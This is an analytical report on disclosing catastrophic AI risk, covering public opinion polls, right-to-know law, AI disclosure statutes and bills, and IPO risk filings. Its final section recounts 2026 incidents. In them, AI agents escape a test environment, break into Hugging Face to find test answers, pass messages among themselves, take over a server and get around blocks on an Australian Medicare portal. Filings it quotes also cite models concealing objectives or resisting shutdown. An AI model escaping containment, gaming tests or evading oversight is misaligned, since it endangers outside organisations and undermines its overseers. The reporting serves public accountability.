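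So vague admissions of uncertainty seem to do more damage than precise ones. This would count against a statement that the risks of AI are uncertain and could be higher or lower than expected. However, the participants read about present facts that officials had measured. The BBC's range was 0.2 percentage points on either side, whereas estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In the second experiment, the size of the range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. If readers barely notice whether a range is wide or narrow, a company can't rely on a range alone to show how widely experts disagree about AI.

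Forecasts are closer to the AI case. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also read that the true figure was between 10% and 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found a similarly small effect for predicted deaths. But in another study the paper cites, people who saw a range for future COVID deaths had less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

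Even if honesty about uncertainty reduces trust somewhat, that may not be a fault. A person who learns that a figure is less certain than she thought should rely on it less. Van der Bles and colleagues likewise write that a fall in trust is "not entirely inappropriate".

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Critics such as Nature's editors worry that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, five about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none.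 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the effect disappeared. With or without the headlines, people thought extinction and similar disasters were much less likely than present harms to occur within ten years.

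This is good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about discrimination or job losses. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because a respondent can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, while a parliament that spends a week debating superintelligence can't spend the same week on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect.

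### What people fear and what they know

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none.

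The first three answers add up to 63%, which supports newspaper reports that most Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity. But the answers described the risk in words, which people interpret very differently. A "moderate" risk may mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The poll also took place within days of Coxon's resignation post, so respondents may have been unusually alarmed. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* sensibly warns against treating majority opinion on this question as a good guide to reality.

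The 17% are more pessimistic than any of the insiders Axios quoted. If they believed Hubinger or Hinton, many of them would become less afraid, since a 20% chance of extinction is far from near certainty. Accurate information would therefore reassure some people as well as frighten others.

In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. So at least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity without supporting a pause. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that a pause wouldn't work, so surveys that measure only fear of AI don't show which policy people want.

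Other pollsters asked different questions in September. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73% doesn't contradict Politico's 63%, because people can be concerned about a risk they think is small. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

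Political differences also depend on the question asked. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 72% of respondents on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk.

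Politico's poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. Support for a pause in AI development was probably 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany. The Russian report describes these figures as the shares who see dangers in AI, but the American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause. In Spain, 39.8% wanted development to continue. All six countries are fairly rich democracies, so their opinions don't show what the rest of the world thinks.

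None of these poll questions tested what respondents knew about AI. Someone could answer that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or that it poses no risk, without knowing what a frontier model is or having heard of a failed safety test. The polls show that many people are worried enough to want information. To find out whether they have it, pollsters would have to ask factual questions, such as whether companies must report accidents or whether anyone outside a company tests its models before release.

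### Publishing and communicating

A long technical report doesn't inform people who can't follow it. The UK Supreme Court applied the same standard to doctors in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board, ruling that a doctor doesn't fulfill her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" she can't be expected to grasp, or by getting her signature on a form.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among the people subject to power that those who hold it use it rightfully. One of his three conditions for it is familiarity, which he distinguishes from "mere transparency". People have to be able to recognize, anticipate and navigate how AI governs them. He calls for "craft, not volume" and recommends plain-language rulebooks that cover what a system is for, what it will not do and what affects its decisions, with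 a record of every change and the reasons for the important ones. A short summary would link to deeper material for researchers and watchdogs, and everything would be kept in one place, in the same format each year. He also wants schools, public bodies and companies to explain regularly how the tools work.

The stable format may be the most useful suggestion for catastrophic risk. If every developer answered the same ten questions about every model, in the same order, a reader could see that a company had stopped answering the question about internal use. The omission would be hard to notice if the report's structure changed each time.

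Abiri writes mainly about AI that makes decisions about people, such as systems that rank posts or screen job applicants. His practical test is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the tool is doing and foresee outcomes well enough to act. Nobody can foresee the outcome of building superintelligence, so a developer can't meet the last condition. The developer could still make its own conduct predictable by stating which test result would make it halt a training run, who would make that decision and how the public would find out.

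A clear and familiar summary can also be false. If legitimacy only means that people believe power is rightful, a company could earn it with a friendly rulebook that left out the worst incidents. Abiri calls one version of this danger "legitimacy-washing", where companies publish rules that don't constrain them. Developers can use his principle to decide how to present material information, but they still need the courts' test to decide what to include.

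He also warns that disclosure can reduce trust if it exposes problems without offering a way to fix them. Developers may read this as a reason to hold back bad news until they have a solution. Withholding such news from a patient would be unacceptable, because she would especially want to know that a problem had no remedy before she agreed to an operation. If a company knows that its model deceives its supervisors but not how to stop it, the public should trust the company's safety claims less.

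## Legal rights to know about hazards and how AI compares

Since 1986, US federal law has given people who live near a factory that stores chlorine the right to know about it, even if no safer chemical exists. Many other countries have similar laws for pollution and dangerous industries. These laws specify who must report what, and to whom, and economists have studied their effects. AI disclosure laws are much newer. Most of them require companies to publish safety plans but let them report accidents to officials in confidence.

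### Chemical plants after Bhopal

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people, many of them asleep nearby. Few residents knew what the plant stored or what to do if it leaked. The following August a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to the hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986.

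Under the Act, a company that holds more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance must tell state and local emergency planners, who write an evacuation plan. Every year it must also send the planners and the fire department an inventory of its hazardous chemicals, which residents can ask to see. If a dangerous amount escapes, the company must notify the planners immediately and then send a written report, which the public can read. The best-known part of the Act covers routine pollution. Factories above a certain size report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a searchable database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

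The main exemption is narrow. A company can withhold the name of a chemical as a trade secret, but not the quantity. The company has to justify the secrecy to the EPA, disclose the general type of chemical, and tell a doctor the name if a patient needs treatment.

Citizens can sue a company that doesn't report, though the Supreme Court weakened this power in 1998. A Chicago steel company had filed nothing for years and submitted its overdue reports only after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, the Court ruled that the group had no standing because no court order could remedy a violation that was already over. A company could therefore withhold its reports until someone noticed, then file them with little risk from a citizen lawsuit.

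Governments can also more easily withdraw information that people have to ask for. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing fifteen people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The company had reported its ammonium nitrate to the state. The next year the Texas attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state health department should keep such inventories confidential for fear of terrorism. He suggested that people ask the companies instead.

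### Whether publication changed anything

Reported releases of the chemicals on the inventory's original list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999, and supporters of the Act often credit publication. Some evidence suggests that publication could have worked by lowering polluters' share prices. The economist James Hamilton found that when the EPA first published the figures in June 1989, publicly traded companies that appeared in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the forty companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

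In both studies the pressure came from investors. There is less evidence of a response from the neighbors, whom the Act was meant to help. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer found that house prices in Massachusetts didn't respond to the published data on releases. Perhaps people already knew which factories were dirty, or hardly anyone looked at the data.

The 45% is also a poor measure of the Act's effect. All large manufacturers had to start reporting at once, which left no similar factories to compare them with, and Congress tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990. Companies supply the figures themselves and may estimate them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the large drops companies reported didn't always show up in the air. Lori Bennear calculated that up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts might be due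 to factories that had fallen below the reporting threshold. For example, a factory that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 drops out of the inventory, although it may still be releasing thousands of pounds a year.

Drinking water provides better evidence. The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act required local water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use a newspaper notice or make copies available. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003 and compared how violations changed at large and small suppliers. They estimated that mailing the reports cut the large suppliers' violations by 30–44%, and their more serious health violations by 40–57%.

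This is a stronger design because the small suppliers show roughly what would have happened without the mailing. But it covers one state, and large suppliers differ from small ones in other ways, such as their ability to pay for new equipment. The study also counts violations, not illnesses, and suppliers can avoid violations without cleaning the water. A year later Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that some Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples to stay within a limit on bacteria. A large supplier broke the rule if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. Three positives out of forty is 7.5%, which is a violation, but twenty more clean samples lower the rate to exactly 5%, which is allowed. An AI developer could improve a reported failure rate the same way, by running more easy tests.

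The water study suggests that disclosure can help even when people have no choice. Households usually can't switch water suppliers, yet the reports seem to have improved suppliers' behavior, presumably because managers disliked embarrassment or expected trouble from local politicians. Those managers knew how to fix the problem, however. If an AI company doesn't know how to make a model stop deceiving its supervisors, embarrassment can make the company try harder or sell less, but can't by itself solve the scientific problem.

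### Rights against governments

In Europe, people also have rights to information that their governments hold. The main treaty is the Aarhus Convention, adopted in 1998. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. It can refuse in order to protect national defense, commercial secrets or a criminal investigation, among other things, but it must interpret these exemptions narrowly. It can't use commercial secrecy to withhold information about emissions that matter for protecting the environment. If there is an imminent threat to health, the authority must immediately volunteer any information that could help people protect themselves.

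The Convention also lets the public take part in decisions about refineries, nuclear reactors and similar projects while "all options are open". This is close to what Hansson wanted when he objected to asking people only to accept or reject a finished proposal.

An AI company is not a public authority, and the results of a hacking test are hardly environmental information, although a data center's electricity use might be. The farmer in Bolivia has a similar right under the Escazú Agreement, a 2018 treaty for Latin America and the Caribbean that Bolivia has ratified. He could ask his government about a model trained in San Francisco, but it would have no records to send him.

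The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than laws that let people request information. *Guerra v. Italy* (1998) was brought by forty women in Manfredonia who lived about a kilometer from a chemical factory. In 1976 a tower there had exploded, releasing several tonnes of a solution containing arsenic trioxide and sending 150 people to the hospital with acute poisoning. The women complained that the authorities had never told them about the dangers or what to do in another accident. They relied on the right to freedom of expression, which includes receiving information. The Court rejected this claim because that right only stops a government from blocking information that someone else wants to share. It doesn't require the government to collect and publish information on its own initiative.

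The women won on a different right, respect for private and family life. When the factory stopped making fertilizer in 1994, they were still waiting for essential information they needed to judge the risks of continuing to live in Manfredonia. So in European law, the state's duty to inform people about a hazard comes from its duty to protect them from it. The reasoning also assumed that the women could use the information to decide to move away, but people can't move away from a risk of extinction.

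Informing people about a hazard doesn't replace protecting them from it. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish dump in Istanbul buried a group of slum houses and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and added that informing the residents would not have been enough without practical measures to keep them safe.

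*Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) is the most useful of these cases for AI because the danger was scientifically uncertain. For decades criminals had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste across ninety municipalities near Naples, where about 2.9 million people live. Cancer rates were high, but nobody could prove that the waste had made a particular resident ill. The Court said that the residents didn't have to prove this because the risk to life was serious and genuine, and that scientific uncertainty didn't excuse the state from acting. It also criticized Italy for keeping some of the information secret for long periods, and gave the government two years to produce a plan, an independent monitoring body and a public information website.

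### Plans for the public, accidents for officials

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules now in force for general-purpose models. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that high-impact capabilities define this category, and that the Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice gives the details of these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death.

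The public gets much less. The Act requires a published summary of the data a model was trained on, which is mainly useful to people worried about copyright. Companies that sign the code also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Nobody has a general right to read the incident reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and details that would compromise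 security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it covers some of the misleading silence that O'Neill's argument condemns.

Under SB 53, developers report accidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The public can't obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around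 safeguards can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

An anonymous summary does not put companies under the pressure that seems to have worked with toxic chemicals. Investors could punish the worst polluters in 1989 because the inventory named them. American nuclear plants are also under more public scrutiny than AI developers in California will be. Their operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within hours, and the Commission publishes most of these reports with the name of the plant. Officials who read an AI company's reports can still order it to explain itself, if they have the power and the staff. But voters comparing two companies' safety records would have to rely on what the companies choose to reveal.

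New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Republican bill in Utah would likewise have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within fifteen days. It passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

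Illinois has passed a frontier law too, SB 315. All three state laws are at risk in Congress.

### The federal bills

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would make companies that train the most capable models publish details of those models, draw up plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

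The dispute is mostly about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the bill's Section 9(b), which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of a disclosure law. Trahan's office told Saxena that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would all be federalized. A national rule has the advantage of giving a voter in Ohio the same rights as one in California. But if Congress chose weak rules, no state could improve on them.

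Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she released an outline in which the federal rules would be a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also cover more kinds of incident and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She hadn't released the full text by the end of November. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the bill's chances next year.

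Anthropic wrote a competing bill. Politico published a confidential draft in October, and a company spokesperson confirmed it, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a secondhand account from Bot Mutiny. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and the bill would protect whistleblowers. Major incidents would be reported to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would also have to tell the Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model would kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion in damage.

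A warning sent only to officials protects people if the officials can act on it. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that a stop order would expire after 45 days, after which the government would have to prove its case again. States couldn't require companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents, which he thinks would end most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws do. The public would depend on one department to act on information that the public might never see. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

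Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated proposals the company had advocated publicly for months, and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and argues that it misses the central problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on October 20 that the company had then promised changes. Wiblin found the promised changes to the preemption clause small. He also objected that Anthropic had made criticism difficult by circulating the bill privately. He conceded that, after its fights with the Trump administration, Anthropic had an understandable reason to oppose giving federal officials broad discretion.

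On November 30 Amodei published an outline that goes further. He now wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, before any release. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They would know far more than readers of a model report, but the public would benefit directly only if the law let them publish their findings.

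In the meantime, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary federal agreement on September 29, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which are ways for a company to supervise itself. Companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law. Amodei welcomed it but pointed out, InfoCom reports, that a single company going back on its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

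### What investors are told

Anthropic has also had to describe its risks to potential investors. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the public did not see the document until October 26. In it, the company warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the section, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's filing.

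Some of the details would interest voters as much as investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic admitted its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to stay in operation.

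Companies write these warnings because securities law requires them to disclose material information, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This resembles the test in *Canterbury v. Spence*, except that the reasonable person is deciding whether to buy shares. The risk of extinction hardly matters to that decision because extinction would destroy every investment equally. Smaller disasters matter to investors mainly because they lead to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Anthropic, for example, warned that an accident at another AI company could hurt its business through "public backlash".

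Long warnings can also be uninformative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down to sound like a normal business. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to list every conceivable danger but little reason to say which ones are likely. An investor who reads that models may resist shutdown learns that this is possible, but she would get far more precise information from a researcher's test results.

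Investors still have stronger rights than everyone else. Someone who bought Anthropic shares relying on a registration statement that left out a material fact can sue for her losses, but a farmer in Bolivia can't sue over what Anthropic didn't tell him. An investment strategist told the Associated Press that companies must explain the risks "so that people understand if they want to participate", which is informed consent. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors. They could refuse the financial risk by not buying, but they would still face the risk of extinction along with everyone else.

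As a public company, Anthropic now has continuing disclosure duties. For example, it must normally file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack it suffered is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule made companies report attacks faster and more consistently, and proposes a similar one for AI incidents, such as systematic model failures. Without such rules, companies don't volunteer much bad news. Of more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed with the SEC, the researchers found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. They also want Congress to reverse a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private and avoid these duties.

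Their proposal would cover accidents that cost a company money, but it leaves out much of what the public would want to know because they deliberately base it on economic effects instead of what they call "abstract capabilities". Suppose a developer's agents broke into a small company's network by mistake and the developer quietly paid $200,000 for the damage. That cost would be trivial to a firm worth a trillion dollars, but the accident would be very significant to a legislator deciding whether companies can control their agents.

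### Whether states already have to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without a new treaty. Their argument rests partly on the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They regard this as a general principle of international law, binding even on states that haven't signed a treaty containing it. The argument also relies on the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that because nobody can rule out extinction, states must regulate AI now, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

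The precautionary principle is the weaker part of the argument, partly because its legal status is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel in a case about genetically modified crops declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend toward making it customary law, which suggests that it didn't yet have that status. The principle also gives governments little guidance when both options could be disastrous, as Aaronson thinks is the case with AI.

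The right to life gives the argument more support. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the judges held Italy responsible even though the link between waste and illness was unproven. But the waste was already in the ground, and the uncertainty was about how many people it had harmed, whereas nobody knows whether an AI capable of killing everyone will ever exist.

Climate change is a closer parallel, because the danger is mostly in the future and every country shares it. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a group of older Swiss women who complained that their government was doing too little about it. The Court based the ruling on the right to private and family life, as in *Guerra*, and found that Switzerland had failed to set adequate limits on its emissions. On the same day it threw out a case by six young Portuguese against Portugal and 32 other countries. It dismissed the claims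 against the other 32 mainly because the applicants weren't under those countries' jurisdiction. By that reasoning, the Court could make a European government regulate an AI company to protect that country's residents, but the farmer in Bolivia couldn't bring the case.

The argument has the least force in the countries where most frontier developers are based. The United States and China don't belong to the European court. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, but the Senate declared that Americans can't rely on it directly in their own courts. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

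Druzin and his co-authors also say that existing rules don't address extinction directly. This has been less accurate since July 2025, when the EU published its code of practice, which lists loss of control over a model among the risks that companies must assess. Even if they are right about the law, they defend a duty to regulate, and a right to know would need a further step. A government can't regulate a danger it knows nothing about, so it would have to make developers report dangers to officials. To require publication as well, a court would have to rely on the reasoning in *Guerra*, that people need the essential facts to judge the risks they live with.

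## What AI companies disclosed about their 2026 incidents, and when

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they currently decide for themselves whether to report misbehavior by their AI agents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report relaying Reuters. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Several agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, so the year's incidents are a fair test of whether companies tell the people they endanger when hardly anyone can force them to.

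A delay in disclosing an incident can have two parts. The detection lag is the time a company takes to notice the incident, and the disclosure lag is the time it then takes to tell the affected organization or the public. A long detection lag usually means poor monitoring, while a long disclosure lag means that people who knew about the incident said nothing.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public heard | Who made it public |
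|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | – | – | July 30 | Anthropic |
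| Google's Gemini incident | May | – | – | About September 19 | The press, then Google |
| Meta's incident | – | – | – | August 5 | Meta |

Dashes mark dates that remain unclear. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured tests. The bottom rows give only the first and last dates for each case, which isn't enough to tell whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to disclose it.

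The public knew about none of these cases until Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Within three weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed at least one incident. Perhaps the news made companies search their records, or perhaps admitting a breach became less embarrassing once a rival had done it. The first was true of OpenAI, which found the Medicare breach during a review that the Hugging Face attack had prompted.

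### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure earlier that week. Hugging Face published this while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

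OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it believed was closed to the internet. Its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on July 19, and staff stopped the tests. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) picked this out as his favorite detail,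 noting that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for something the victim had already done. OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity "internally", which is accurate about the alarm but leaves out how much Hugging Face contributed to the diagnosis.

OpenAI told the victim the same day it suspected its own agents, and told the public a day later. The detection lag was longer than the seven days that had passed since the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to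 stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

It is therefore hard to say when OpenAI "knew". Some employees knew part of what was happening eight weeks before July 20, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. If the delay is counted only from when senior people put the facts together, a disorganized company will always appear to disclose promptly. It would be fairer to count from when someone at the company first had good reason to suspect that outsiders were in danger, and by that measure OpenAI's delay probably began before the attack.

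An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face. On May 26, agents in a separate OpenAI experiment used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and its staff seem to have noticed the forbidden internet access without realizing where it led. But if Hugging Face had been told in May that OpenAI's agents were misusing its users' accounts, it could have canceled the credentials and watched for further misuse.

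OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On July 21 it described one of the models involved as an "even more capable pre-release model", and a week later it explained that this was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In the same update it reported "a small number of cases" in which agents had used exposed credentials on other services. By October it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, so it was not necessarily hiding the rest. Early disclosure is usually incomplete, and a company can publish dated corrections, as OpenAI did here.

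### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance system, Medicare, has a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics. On June 18 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got around blocks on the site and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. A voter might still care about the breach, because the agent had reached a foreign government's system and the people running it did not know.

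On November 23, at a senator's request, Australia's government tabled in parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after going back over billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10. The detection lag was therefore at most 55 days and the disclosure lag at least 29, which together make the 84 days that the government complained about. That count runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email; in a single time zone it is 83. Twenty-nine days is almost twice the limit in California's new law, though that law defines incidents so narrowly that this one probably wouldn't count.

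OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave much the same reason at the inquiry's hearing in Sydney on October 6. He also apologized, saying that the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

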